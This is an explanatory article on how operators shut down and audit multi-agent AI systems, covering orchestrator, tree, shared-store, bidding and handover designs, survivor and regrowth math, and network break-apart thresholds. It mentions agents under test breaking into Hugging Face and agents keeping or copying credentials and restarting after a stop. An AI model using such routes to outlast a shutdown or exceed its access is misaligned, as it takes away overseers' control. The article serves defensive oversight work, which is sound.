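# Shutting down and auditing AI systems made of many agents

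## What is being stopped: agents, instances and distributed systems

A multi-agent AI system is a group of running AI models that work together on a job. Each has its own part of the task and its own connection to software such as a web browser or a code editor. Computer scientists have studied programs that solve problems in groups since the 1970s, when the field was called distributed artificial intelligence. Current systems run on large language models, and companies use them for work that splits easily, such as running several web searches at once, reviewing code and fetching records. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports that a lead agent with several helpers beat a single agent by 90.2% on the company's own research test, but that such systems use about 15 times as many tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) as an ordinary chat.

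Someone eventually has to stop a system made of many agents, because it has gone wrong, costs too much or is no longer needed. When work is spread over many agents, losing any one of them doesn't end it. But most such systems still share a few dependencies, such as one model service or one account, that someone can switch off. Stopping these systems became a practical problem in July 2026, when agents under test at OpenAI broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Days earlier, staff had removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service the agents were using to pass messages, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

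### One job, three agents

Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the manual page for running the company's programming agent in groups, gives the example of a code review, in which a proposed change to a program is checked. The feature is still experimental and off by default. The user asks for three reviewers, one for security, one for performance and one for test coverage, and a lead then combines their findings.

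Every reviewer runs on a model's weights, the many numbers that are set by training and determine how the model responds. Weights have an effect only once a computer loads them and feeds them text, and one running copy of a model is called an instance. The three reviewers can run on the same weights and still behave differently, because each has its own instructions and its own context window, the stretch of text that the model works from. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines an instance more finely, by a context window and the user who began it, so even asking a chatbot to regenerate its answer creates a new instance. This definition fits the way providers work, because one set of weights in a server's memory can serve many customers' conversations. Ending the security reviewer therefore does not unload the model, and unloading the model would also end the other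 conversations that use it.

An agent is an instance with tools, which are functions that let it read files, run commands or send messages. Software around the model gives it the state of the job, carries out any tool call the model produces, returns the result and repeats the process. Anthropic similarly defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". There is less agreement on how much independence a program needs to count as an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, set working thresholds instead of choosing among the definitions. Among other things, a product had to make at least three tool calls on its own and be able to write to a computer as well as converse.

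*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) makes a related distinction between a model and the AI system that contains it along with other components. Most of what the user of the code review can stop is in those other components (the loop, the tools and the accounts), while Anthropic holds the model's weights.

The lead is an orchestrator, an agent or program that divides a job, assigns the parts and collects the results. The reviewers are workers. In some systems, workers start their own workers, and Chan and colleagues call the instances in such a chain ancestors and descendants. Claude Code does not allow teams within teams, but a reviewer can still use short-lived helpers.

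If the three reviewers had no lead, each would read the same list, take any open part, and pick up a colleague's part if that colleague dropped out. They would then be peers, meaning agents of equal standing that can take over one another's work. Claude Code's teams already work partly this way, since the reviewers can message each other directly and claim tasks themselves.

With or without a lead, the agents need shared stores where they can leave tasks and results. Anthropic gives them a task list, which marks each item as pending, in progress or completed, and a mailbox file for each agent, all on the user's disk. Other systems use a queue, a message board or a database.

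The reviewers also all depend on the same model service, which they call with a credential (a key, token or password that lets an agent use a service). Anything that all or most of the agents need is a shared dependency, and some of these are common to the whole industry. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 products in their index relied on just three families of models: GPT, Claude and Gemini.

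### Distributed and decentralised

A system is distributed if it runs in several places, and decentralised if no single part directs the rest. A thousand workers on a thousand machines, all directed by one orchestrator, form a distributed system that is not decentralised. Three peer agents on one laptop are decentralised, since none directs the others, but they are not distributed, and shutting down the laptop stops all three.

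Writers have long used "distributed" and "decentralised" without clearly separating them. *A Study in a Hybrid Centralised-Swarm Agent Community* (2007) describes a multi-agent system as "a distributed, decentralised system", and lists graceful degradation among the advantages of decentralisation, meaning that such systems get worse gradually as parts fail instead of failing all at once. The thousand-worker system degrades this way when it loses workers, so the job only slows down if a hundred of them drop out. But if the orchestrator drops out, nothing assigns new parts of the job or collects the finished ones, although workers that have already started may keep running for a while.

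Newer work mostly distinguishes systems with many agents from decentralised systems. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) treats decentralisation as one of four designs for systems of several agents, alongside independent, centralised and hybrid designs. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) likewise reserves "fully decentralised" for systems that abandon central orchestration.

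Chan and colleagues use "decentralised" differently. They call a deployment decentralised when users run an AI system for themselves, on their own or rented computers, whatever its internal chain of command. A lead agent and three reviewers running on a downloaded model on someone's home computer would be decentralised in that sense but centralised in the sense above. Their usage concerns who runs the machines, which matters for finding the person who can turn them off. From here on, "centralised" and "decentralised" describe who directs the agents.

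CBS News, in *What is an "AI swarm"*, describes a swarm as a group of AIs that work together towards a shared goal. This describes both the thousand obedient workers and a crowd of peers. The article also compares swarms to bees, which divide up tasks without direction from a queen, but that comparison fits only the peers.

### Five acts that go by the name of shutdown

An order to shut the code review down could mean any of five things. Each of them can succeed while the next one fails.

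The mildest way to stop an agent is to pause it so that it can continue later. In Claude Code, a user viewing the security reviewer's transcript can press Escape to interrupt its current turn. The reviewer stops with its conversation intact. But its task is still on the list, and a message from the lead or another reviewer can restart it.

Cancelling the task withdraws the assignment but leaves the agent running. If the user tells the lead to drop the security review, the lead takes it off the list and no security report will arrive. Anthropic built these agents to claim the next open task on their own when they finish one, so the reviewer may soon start on another part of the job. It may also sit idle and out of sight. Once every agent in the panel is idle, Claude Code hides their rows after 30 seconds, but the agents keep running.

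When most people hear "kill", they think of ending a process, which is a program that the operating system is currently executing. The user can stop a reviewer by selecting it and pressing a key. The lead can also send a shutdown request, which the reviewer can accept or reject with an explanation. A reviewer that accepts still finishes its current request or tool call before it stops.

Even if all three processes end, the token that let the security reviewer read the company's code is still valid, and any program that holds it can use it. The reviewer may have copied the token into a note on the shared list or started a test server that needs it. Stopping the reviewer would not delete the note or shut down the server.

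An operator can withdraw an agent's access by revoking credentials, closing accounts or blocking network routes. This can stop even agents that nobody has located, because an agent's loop has no model output to act on if all its calls to the model service fail. Some products combine this with milder measures. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes one from MuleSoft, a Salesforce company. It lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials that the agent needs.

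Several parties may have to act, because the code host controls the repository token and the model company controls the model account. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) names interruptibility as one of ten principles for managing the risks of agents, and describes responsibility for those risks as spread across developers, deployers, cloud providers and open-source projects. Chan and colleagues point out that an outsider who wants a malfunctioning system stopped may not know whom to contact.

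Suppose the company finds everyone it needs and revokes every key the reviewers held. If a scheduled job runs the same review each night and has permission to request new keys, it will have started three new reviewers by morning.

The remaining option is to remove the ability to restart, which means dealing with whatever would bring the work back: schedules, saved state, spare copies, and recovery software that restarts failed programs. Engineers include these for good reasons. Restarting a long job from the beginning is expensive and annoys users, so Anthropic had its research system save the lead agent's plan, take regular checkpoints, retry failed steps and resume from the point where an error occurred. In Claude Code, the task list stays on disk after the session ends. If the lead agent messages a reviewer that is no longer running, the software can restart the reviewer in the same session,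 with its saved conversation restored and the message as its next instruction.

A survivor is an agent, scheduled job or stored copy that can still act after a stop. Regrowth is the return of stopped agents through survivors or recovery software. Removing the ability to restart does not include the other four acts. For example, deleting the nightly schedule does not affect three reviewers that are already running.

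### Four tests of a completed stop

None of the five acts is enough to call the job stopped. A stop is complete when the job passes all of these tests:

1. **Nothing is running.** The count has to include idle agents that a screen no longer shows, and orphans, which are agents that keep running after the agent or program that started them has ended. Anthropic warns that a terminal session can outlive the Claude Code session that created it, and gives the commands for finding and ending such leftovers. Updates can also throw the count off. During an update to its research system Anthropic keeps the old and the new version running side by side and moves traffic across gradually, so anyone who counts agents on the new version alone will come up short.
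2. **No permission remains usable.** This covers the credentials that the operator gave out and also any that the agents copied, created or found along the way. The sure way to check a key is to try it and see the service refuse it.
3. **No scheduled trigger is waiting.** A timer, an unread message in a mailbox and an unclaimed task on a list can each set off more work. So can a pending retry: an agent that is waiting to repeat a failed call to the model service does nothing visible in the meantime, and to an observer it may look finished.
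4. **No copy or recovery program will restart the work.** A copy here may be a saved conversation, a duplicate of the whole set-up on another machine, or the weights themselves.

The fourth test is whether any program or person is ready to load the model and give it the job. The model itself can remain, because a file of weights does nothing until something loads it and gives it the job. The team that ordered the code review therefore doesn't need to delete Claude's weights, which it couldn't do anyway, or a model it has downloaded to its own disk. Software can check for programs that would restart the work, but it can't rule out a colleague opening the saved task list on Monday and typing "carry on", so the people around the system also need to know about the stop.

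The tests also have to hold at the same time. An operator who finds no processes running at 12:00 and deletes the schedule at 12:10 will miss the reviewers that the schedule started at 12:05.

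## Find out how the work is divided

An operator can't run the four tests without knowing where the agents, permissions, triggers and copies are, and that depends on how the system divides its work. Some systems have a single program that can be ended to stop all new assignments, but others don't. Five recurring patterns differ in who assigns the tasks, where progress is recorded, what happens when a worker disappears, and what everything depends on.

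### An orchestrator with workers

The lead agent in Anthropic's research system first writes a plan and saves it outside its context window, because the software cuts the context off at 200,000 tokens and the plan could be lost. The lead then starts workers and gives each one an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and the limits of its task. The workers search separately and return what they find. The lead merges the findings. It then either starts more workers or ends the search and passes everything to another agent, which adds the citations.

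In the version Anthropic described in 2025, the lead waits for a batch of workers to finish before it goes on, so one slow search can hold up the entire job. The lead also can't redirect its workers while it waits, so an order to stop that reaches only the lead may leave them running. The lead can replace a worker that disappears, but if the lead itself disappears, nothing merges the results until someone or something restarts it from the saved plan.

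Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm*, a help page for users of the Chinese company's Kimi models, describes a much larger version of this pattern, with up to 300 workers under one orchestrator and over 4,000 tool calls per task. The orchestrator makes up the workers' roles to suit the job, so nobody writes them in advance. *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of how well models direct such groups, defines an agent swarm as a system in which a single orchestrator creates workers while the job is running, and the workers can differ in role, model and tools. For a responder, this means that a product sold as a swarm may well have one orchestrator in charge, and its configuration files won't list the workers.

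The orchestrator and the workers may also use models from different companies. In one experiment in *SwarmResearch* (2026), a paper on coding agents for open-ended problems, the workers ran on MiniMax-M2.5 and the orchestrator ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, because the MiniMax model struggled as the orchestrator. Closing the MiniMax account would have stopped the workers but left the orchestrator running.

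### Workers that start workers

This pattern can have more than two levels. A worker with permission to start agents can split its task, assign the pieces, merge the results into one report and pass it upwards. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Reid Smith, 1980) describes this kind of hierarchy for networks of cooperating computers. A computer that accepts a task may divide it further and become the manager of the computers that take the parts.

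A long task can also produce a chain of agents even if nobody planned to divide it. Anthropic describes agents that, when their context windows are nearly full, hand the job to new agents with empty ones.

Each agent in a tree may know only about the workers directly below it, so the record of progress is scattered. Suppose an agent in the middle disappears. The agent above it notices a missing report and starts a replacement, which splits the task again and starts its own workers. The original workers, now orphans, may still be working on the same pieces. The tree then has more agents than before the loss, and the orchestrator at the top has no record of the extra ones. Claude Code prevents much of this by banning teams within teams.

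### A shared store from which equals take tasks

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published in early 2026 by the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini, describes 16 agents that wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. The agents had no orchestrator and worked through a shared repository managed by git, a program that tracks changes to files and merges the work of several authors.

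Each agent ran in its own container, an isolated environment with its own files, and started by copying the repository into it. It then picked a task and claimed it by adding a text file to a folder of current tasks. If two agents claimed the same task, git rejected the second claim and that agent had to choose another task. After finishing, the agent merged in the others' changes, uploaded its own and deleted the claim. The repository was the product, so nobody had to combine the agents' work at the end.

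If an agent stops partway through a task, its claim file stays behind, because that agent was supposed to delete it. The task then looks taken until another agent or a person removes the file. Meanwhile, the other 15 agents keep working on whatever tasks are open.

The agents also ran inside an endless loop, a script of a few lines that started a new session whenever the last one ended. This is about the simplest case of regrowth an operator could meet, and the operator has to end the script before the sessions. Carlini reports that one agent accidentally stopped its own loop by ending every process of the shell that was running it.

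Because there is no orchestrator to remove, the repository is the obvious place to intervene. Taking it offline stops agents from claiming tasks and delivering work, but they can still edit their local copies, and the loops keep starting sessions.

### Bidding for tasks

Smith's trees were part of a larger scheme in which computers (he calls them nodes) find work for one another by a kind of tender. The node that has a task acts as its manager and works through these steps:

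1. It announces the task, with a short description, the conditions for taking part, the information a bid should contain, and a deadline.
2. Idle nodes rank the announcements they have received and bid on the most suitable one.
3. The manager ranks the bids and awards the task, before the deadline if a satisfactory bid arrives early.
4. The winner, now the contractor, does the work and sends interim or final reports to the manager, which processes the results.

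Smith's example is a simulated network of sensors that maps vehicle traffic. Node 25 announces that it needs sensor data from area A. Node 42 replies with its position and a list of three sensors, and node 25 awards it a contract that names two of them. A node has no fixed rank and can be a manager for one task and a contractor for another.

The nodes share no memory, so the manager and contractor of each task hold the information about its progress. If a contractor fails, its manager can detect this and announce the task again. No single node's failure can block the bidding altogether, as Smith also says, but each task still depends on its manager. If node 25 fails, other nodes can still announce and bid on tasks, but node 42 is left collecting data for a manager that has failed.

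All the nodes need a way to exchange messages and a common format for them. Blocking the messages stops the bidding but not contracts already under way. A node can also have several awards queued, and will start the next when it finishes the current one.

New nodes can join by listening for announcements and bidding, without first notifying the other nodes. This suited Smith, who wanted networks that were easy to extend. For a responder, it means that there may be no membership list, and that even a complete count of nodes may be wrong a few minutes later.

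### Handover between peers

An agent that already knows which peer should do a task can skip the tender. In Smith's directed award, the manager sends the task straight to one node, which accepts it or refuses with a reason, such as not meeting the conditions. In a full handover, the sender passes on the job with its notes, and the receiver continues from there. The receiver may return the result or hand the job to a third agent.

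Peers can also work on the same problem at the same time. In the decentralised design that *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* tested, every agent could message every other. The agents shared their reasoning over several rounds until they reached a consensus, and each kept its own history of the debate. If one agent stops, the others still have most of the discussion. A job that passes from one agent to the next is more fragile, because only the current holder has the latest state. If that agent stops, the job stalls unless an earlier holder has a copy and notices that the current holder has stopped responding.

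Handover is harder to trace when the peers belong to different organisations. An early example is Moonshot's Claw Groups feature, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes as coordination across vendors, with people also taking part. If a company's agent hands a task to a supplier's agent and the company then shuts its own agent down, the task continues on the supplier's computers, under the supplier's credentials. The company can ask the supplier to stop the task but can't stop it directly. Each organisation also holds only its own part of the record.

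The table compares the five patterns. When the agents are language models, all five also depend on at least one model service.

| Pattern | Who assigns tasks | Where progress sits | If a worker disappears | What everything depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator and workers | The orchestrator | In the orchestrator's context and saved plan; unreported results sit with the workers | The orchestrator can start a replacement, but the job may hang while it waits | The orchestrator |
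| Tree | Every agent that has workers | Level by level, with no complete list at the top | The agent above can replace it; the agents below become orphans | The top orchestrator for the final result, and the head of each branch for its part |
| Shared store | No one; agents claim tasks themselves | In the store and in local copies | Its claim stays until something clears it; the others take the remaining tasks | The store |
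| Bidding | The manager of each task | With that task's manager and contractor | The manager announces the task again | The message network and a common format |
| Handover between peers | The peer that currently has the job | With the current holder; earlier holders may have copies | The job stalls unless another peer notices and has a copy | A route between the peers, and the services of every organisation involved |

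Many systems need more than one row. Claude Code's teams have a lead, a shared task list and direct messages between workers, so if the lead is lost, workers can still get assignments from the list or from each other.

### Checking 120 files in three ways

Suppose six agents have to check 120 files, and each agent checks one file per minute. Without losses, they finish in 20 minutes. Something fails after ten minutes, when they have checked 60 files.

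In the orchestrator version, each worker receives 20 files and reports once, at the end. In the shared-store version, all 120 files are on a list and each agent claims one at a time, so when the failure happens, 60 are done, six are in progress and 54 are unclaimed. In the bidding version, a manager awards six batches of 20 files, and a seventh machine on the network is idle.

| | One worker is lost | The orchestrator or manager is lost | The shared store is lost |
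|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator and workers | Five workers report on 100 files. The orchestrator must reassign the other 20, including ten that the lost worker had already checked. | The workers check all 120 files, but nothing collects the six reports. | Work continues. If the orchestrator fails later, its saved plan is gone. |
| Shared store | The other agents finish 119 files. The last one stays claimed until something clears it. | There is none to lose. | The agents finish the six files in hand, but can't deliver results or claim more. Earlier results survive only in local copies. |
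| Bidding | The manager announces the missing 20 files again and the idle machine takes them. | The contractors check all 120 files, but nothing merges the reports. Other jobs on the network continue. | There is none to lose. If the message network fails, the contractors finish their batches but can't report. |

After the orchestrator ends, six workers go on for another ten minutes with working credentials. The stop can still look successful, because no report ever arrives. If the workers' job had been to correct the files instead of checking them, they would have changed 60 more files in that time.

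The size of each assignment also matters. In the orchestrator's version, losing a worker also loses the ten checks it had finished but not reported. In the shared-store version, it loses at most the work on one file. Removing agents one by one from the shared-store version therefore destroys almost no finished work, although it slows the job. If three of the six agents are removed after ten minutes, the other three need about 20 minutes to finish the rest instead of ten.

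### Why developers divide work

The number of agents a responder should expect depends on why the developer used several. Often the reason is a single agent's limited context window. Moonshot AI's product announcement, *Kimi Introduces Agent Swarm*, gives the example of one agent surveying a hundred companies. Its context fills up, the software summarises the older material to make room, and the later reasoning suffers from the missing detail. Separate agents can keep their own notes and report only their conclusions. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* gives a smaller example, in which one agent reads a customer's whole order history and passes only 50 to 100 tokens to the main agent.

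Another reason to divide work among agents is to save time. Anthropic had its lead agent start three to five workers at once, each using several tools in parallel, and reports that this cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%. Moonshot claims on its help page that its swarm is about 4.5 times as fast as a single agent, but the abstract of its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), says "up to" 4.5 times. The help page also gives a smaller gain on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. The swarm needed about 40% fewer critical steps, a measure that counts only the slowest worker at each stage. If all steps take equally long, that makes it about 1.7 times as fast. Accuracy on the same test rose from 15.9% to 33.3%. All these figures come from the companies that sell the systems.

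Dividing the work also uses more computing on one question. In Anthropic's analysis of BrowseComp results, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in performance by itself. The 90.2% gain the company reported for a team of agents over a single agent is therefore hard to interpret, because a team that reads and writes far more text might do better however it is organised.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, by researchers at Google and MIT, removed that difference by giving teams and single agents the same computing budget. It covered 260 combinations of model, task set and design. The average effect of using a team was close to zero, at -0.3%, but it varied widely by task. Teams with an orchestrator did 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis, where one agent can read the news while a second studies company filings and a third looks at operations.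 So extra tokens can't fully explain the gains.

Teams did worst on planning tasks in the game Minecraft, where every team design performed 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. A single agent could make a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the material and crafting the wall. The team split this work among three agents. One handled the recipe, another handled the inventory, which every agent could already see, and the third did the crafting.

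Even where the teams got similar results, they used more tokens. A single agent solved about three times as many tasks per thousand tokens as a team with an orchestrator, and five times as many as a hybrid team, which combines an orchestrator with messages between peers. On software repairs, every team design did slightly worse than one agent. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* suggests that teams stop being worthwhile once a single agent can solve about 45% of the tasks. This rule fitted 94% of cases on two of the six task sets, but the statistical effect behind it became uncertain when the analysis accounted for the small number of task sets. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and no team had more than nine agents.

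Moonshot launched its swarm in January 2026 with up to 100 workers and raised the limit to 300 in April. If the 45% rule held for newer models, developers would instead have less reason to use teams as single agents improved. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* rates the evidence for the 100-worker limit as high and for the 300-worker limit as medium-high, because the higher figure comes from product material.

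Moonshot also trains the orchestrator to divide work. *Kimi K2.5* reports that this training updates the orchestrator but not the workers. According to Moonshot's help page, the reward depends on the quality of the result, whether the work ran in parallel, and how many subtasks the workers completed. Without such rewards, an orchestrator may hand everything to one worker or invent pointless subtasks. The number of agents in a job therefore depends partly on training, and no setting gives it in advance.

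Large groups suit work that splits into independent pieces. In Moonshot's showcase, 300 workers searched for the top three creators in each of 100 YouTube niches. Software development is harder to divide this way. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured teams of agents that develop web applications and found that tokens per agent were lowest at around eight agents. Larger teams used more tokens per agent, and total use rose with every agent added.

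Carlini's project ran into the same difficulty with 16 agents. While the compiler was failing many separate tests, each agent could fix a different failure. But compiling the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, was one very large task, and every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. Carlini got them working in parallel again by using GCC, an established compiler, to compile most of the kernel's files, so that each agent met different bugs in the remaining files. The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000.

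How the agents are organised can also affect results when spending is fixed. *SwarmResearch* compared its orchestrated coding agents with CORAL, another multi-agent system, at $50 per task for each system. The orchestrated agents did better on ten of the 15 problems and equally well on two.

Early versions of Anthropic's research system delegated badly, starting 50 workers for simple questions. When the lead agent gave only a vague instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one worker looked into the car industry's chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. Anthropic then added rough agent counts to the lead's instructions: one agent for a simple fact, two to four workers for a comparison, and more than ten for complex research. A responder who knows such rules can make a first estimate of the number of agents, and has reason to be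 suspicious if 50 are running on a job meant for three.

### The inventory

Design documents help, but the message record shows how the system is working now. If nearly all messages pass through one agent, that agent is probably an orchestrator. If the agents rarely write to each other and all use the same folder or queue, they are sharing a store. Announcements to every agent, followed by replies to the announcer, suggest that the agents are bidding for tasks. A gap in the record may mean that a task has gone to another organisation.

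The responder then needs a dated list of the following:

- Everything that can start an agent, including workers with that permission, loops, schedules and people. For Carlini's compiler team this would be the 16 loops and Carlini himself.
- Every running agent, with the machine it runs on and the agent or program that started it. The maximum number that the software allows belongs here too, because an orchestrator can add workers after the count.
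- Every place that holds tasks, claims, plans or results. Carlini's team had one shared repository and a copy in each container.
- Work that an agent has accepted but not begun, such as queued awards and unread messages.
- The model services and accounts in use, listed separately for orchestrators and workers.
- The credentials each agent holds, and the systems they open.
- The network routes by which agents reach each other, their stores and the outside world.
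- Every organisation or person who has received part of the job, with a contact who can stop it there.

If there is time, the responder should copy the plan and the list of workers from the orchestrator before shutting the orchestrator down, because that may be the only complete list. If the agents are arranged in a tree, even this list may include only the first level of workers, so the responder has to repeat the same questions for each worker listed.

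## Estimate what must be stopped, and why many agents are harder to stop than one

Once the operator has an inventory, the next step is to estimate how much of it has to stop and how likely the stop is to work. People who worry about large groups of agents usually argue that a job is harder to shut down when many agents share it than when one does it all.

A system of many agents is harder to stop than a single agent, partly because no one agent is essential. Ending one of the 16 agents in Carlini's compiler project would have left 15 at work. Replacements can also take over, using the plans, task lists and finished results that sit outside any one agent. And a complete stop has to reach every agent, so each additional agent is another chance for the stop to fail.

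Replacement and stored progress don't require many agents. A single agent has both if it runs in an endless loop and saves its plan on disk. It can therefore be harder to stop than a team of ten agents that have no recovery software and keep all their notes in their own context windows. A larger group always has more agents to reach and, if they can do each other's work, more spares.

How many agents must be stopped depends on what an agent left running could do. If 100 agents are only running up a bill, stopping 95 of them solves most of the problem. But if each has a password that lets it delete the company's customer records, a single agent left running can do as much damage as all 100. The calculations below assume that every agent must be stopped.

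### How many there are

The estimate should count everything that could act or start an agent at the moment of the stop. This count can be far smaller than the number of agents that have ever run. Carlini's project ran nearly 2,000 sessions, but an operator stopping it at any moment would have had to end only 16 loops and the 16 sessions inside them.

Some agents may be missing from every list. An operator with two separate lists can estimate how many, using a method ecologists use to count animals from two rounds of trapping. Suppose the process list shows 90 agents, the model account's usage log shows 80, and 72 appear on both. The process list then includes 72 of the 80 agents in the log, or 90%. If it also includes 90% of all agents, there are about 100. The two lists together contain 98 different agents, so about two are on neither.

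The method assumes that an agent missing from one list is no more likely to be missing from the other. This is often wrong for the agents that matter most. An agent running on an unmonitored machine with a credential it found would probably be missing from both lists, so the operator should treat the estimate as a minimum.

### The chance that every stop works

Suppose that each attempt to stop an agent works with probability q, independently of the others. The chance that all n attempts succeed is then q^n. If q is 0.99 and there are 100 agents, the chance of stopping them all is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The table gives the result for other numbers of agents. Its last column gives the highest miss rate at which an operator could still be 99% confident of stopping every agent.

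| Agents | Chance that all stop, if each stop is 99% reliable | Average number of survivors | Tolerable miss rate for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97% | 0.03 | 1 in 300 |
| 16 | 85% | 0.16 | 1 in 1,600 |
| 100 | 37% | 1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 300 | 5% | 3 | 1 in 30,000 |
| 1,200 | 0.0006% | 12 | 1 in 119,000 |

The 99% is only an example, and the real figure will depend on the method and the agents. But at almost any realistic figure, one round of separate stops will miss at least one of 1,200 agents.

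An operator can improve these odds by trying again. With 100 agents, there is a 98% chance that no more than three survive the first round. If a second round is also 99% reliable for each agent, an average of one agent in 10,000 will survive both. The chance of a complete stop then rises to 99% for 100 agents and 89% for 1,200. A third round raises the chance for 1,200 agents above 99%.

Repeating the shutdown helps catch agents missed by accident, such as when a message timed out or a machine was briefly busy, but every round will miss an agent that isn't in the inventory. The calculation also assumes that surviving agents do nothing between rounds.

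### Survivors that start new agents

An agent that survives the shutdown may have permission to start others, or may leave a message that causes recovery software to start them. The outcome then depends on whether people can stop agents faster than new ones start. Mathematicians model this as a branching process, in which each member of a population leaves a random number of successors.

Let R be the average number of agents that each survivor restarts before someone stops it. Assume that restarts happen at random moments at a steady rate, so that their number follows what statisticians call a Poisson distribution, and that each restarted agent behaves in the same way as the survivor that started it. A line of agents dies out only if the line of every agent that the survivor restarted also dies out. If s is the chance that one survivor's line dies out, this gives the equation

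s = e^(R(s − 1))

where the solution to use is the smallest one between 0 and 1.

A stop that is 99% reliable leaves an average of five survivors in a group of 500. If R is 1.5, each survivor's line has a probability s of about 0.42 of dying out. The chance that all five die out is 0.42^5, or about 1%. In the other 99% of cases, the group grows back. Its average size is 38 after five generations of restarts and nearly 290 after ten, even though responders stop every agent they find.

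If R is 0.8, the only solution between 0 and 1 is s = 1, so every line dies out. Each survivor accounts on average for 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5 agents, including itself. The responders therefore have to stop about 25 agents instead of five, but they will finish.

An operator can turn the threshold R = 1 into a deadline for stopping each agent. Suppose that a survivor restarts one agent every 20 minutes on average. R is then 1.5 if responders take 30 minutes to find and stop each agent, and 0.8 if they take 16 minutes. To get R below 1, they have to take less than 20 minutes or slow the restarts down, for instance by lowering the number of agents that an account can start per hour. Halving the restart rate lowers R as much as halving the response time.

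Real groups of agents can't grow forever. The software may cap the number of workers, the account may have a spending limit, and the job may run out of tasks. These limits reduce the damage when R is above 1, but they don't bring the number of agents to zero.

Stopping sessions faster doesn't help against Carlini's loops, which started exactly one new session whenever one ended. When restarts are random and average exactly one per session, a line of sessions still dies out eventually, because its last sessions happen to start no replacements. A loop always starts a replacement, so its line can't die out this way. An operator therefore has to work out which restarts are random and which are automatic.

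### Breaking the group apart

A responder may not need to reach every agent. If the agents depend on one another, it might be enough to remove so many that the rest can no longer work together. Physicists have studied this question for networks such as the internet, where routers fail and attackers choose their targets.

They treat the agents as nodes in a network, with links between those that communicate. In the simplest case, a random network, every pair of nodes is equally likely to be linked. If agents have c links on average, an agent reached by following a link has, on average, c further links. If a responder removes a fraction f of all agents at random, an average of (1 − f) × c of those further links still lead to an agent. While that number is above one, each step outwards reaches more than one new agent on average, and a large connected group survives. When it is below one, every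 path soon ends. The same threshold applies to regrowth, where the number counts restarts instead of links.

*Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns* derived a general condition for when a network breaks apart. The review *Statistical mechanics of complex networks* shows that a random network does so when f, the fraction of agents removed at random, reaches 1 − 1/c, where c is the average number of links per agent. With an average of four links per agent, that is 75%.

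If 1,000 agents have four links each on average and a responder removes 500 of them at random, about 400 of the other 500 can still reach one another, directly or through others. After 700 removals, the largest connected group has roughly 90 of the remaining 300. After 800, only small clusters and single agents remain.

Many real networks are not random in this sense. Most of their nodes have few links, and a few hubs have a great many. Albert, Jeong and Barabási, in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, a paper from 2000, compared what happens to such networks when nodes fail at random and when an attacker removes the hubs first. Random failures did little harm, because they mostly hit nodes that hardly mattered, but the networks fell apart quickly once the hubs went. (The preprint of this paper puts the breaking point of a random network with four links per node at 28%, which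 conflicts with the formula above. The later review uses the formula, as does Barabási's textbook.)

*Network robustness and fragility* calculated that a network built like the internet keeps a large connected group even after losing more than 80% of its nodes at random. The textbook *Network Science* estimates breaking points for ten real networks. An email network breaks apart after losing 92% of its nodes at random, but after losing only 4% if the best-connected nodes are removed first. For a power grid, which has less extreme hubs, the figures are 61% and 20%.

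An orchestrator with workers is the most extreme hub network, because every link runs through one agent. In a group of 300 workers and one orchestrator, a randomly chosen agent has a 1 in 301 chance of being the orchestrator. A responder who knows which agent is the orchestrator can end all coordination by removing it.

The hub may also be something other than an agent. A map of the messages between Carlini's 16 agents would have shown no connections, so a useful map has to include their repository as a node, along with any queues and message boards.

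But agents can keep working after their network breaks apart. *Network resilience* (2020), another review, defines robustness in this field as a network's ability to keep its nodes connected when some of them fail. Connectivity is a good measure of whether a router still works, because a router's whole purpose is to pass traffic between others, but an agent can do things by itself. The 200 agents left after 800 removals may each have a model service, working credentials and a half-finished task, none of which requires another agent. In the previous section's example, six workers kept checking files for ten minutes after losing their orchestrator.

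The network calculation therefore measures how many agents a responder must remove to end coordination. This is still useful because isolated agents can't share a password one of them has found or pass a task to a peer. But rebuilding the agents' message service did not prevent the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. A responder who breaks the links first may also lose the route for sending the agents a stop order.

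### Teams with a faulty or corrupted member

All of this is theory, and most of it predates language models. Experiments on teams of language models have usually kept every agent running and made one of them bad at its job or hostile. They measure how well a team copes with damage, which is relevant to the first claim in the argument, that no single part is essential.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, made one agent faulty in each of six existing systems of two to five agents. In some runs they rewrote the agent's instructions so that it would make subtle mistakes, and in others they inserted errors into its messages. The other agents had no warning. The teams wrote code, solved arithmetic problems with hidden traps, translated sentences and judged which of two chatbots had given the better answer.

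In two of the systems, each agent passed its work to the next in a line. Performance there fell by 23.7% on average. In two others the agents exchanged messages as equals, and performance fell by 10.5%. The last two had an agent above the others that made the final decision, and the fall was only 5.5%. (The paper's conclusion gives larger falls for this hierarchical design, 12.1% and 9.2% for the two ways of introducing errors, but still ranks it as the most resilient.)

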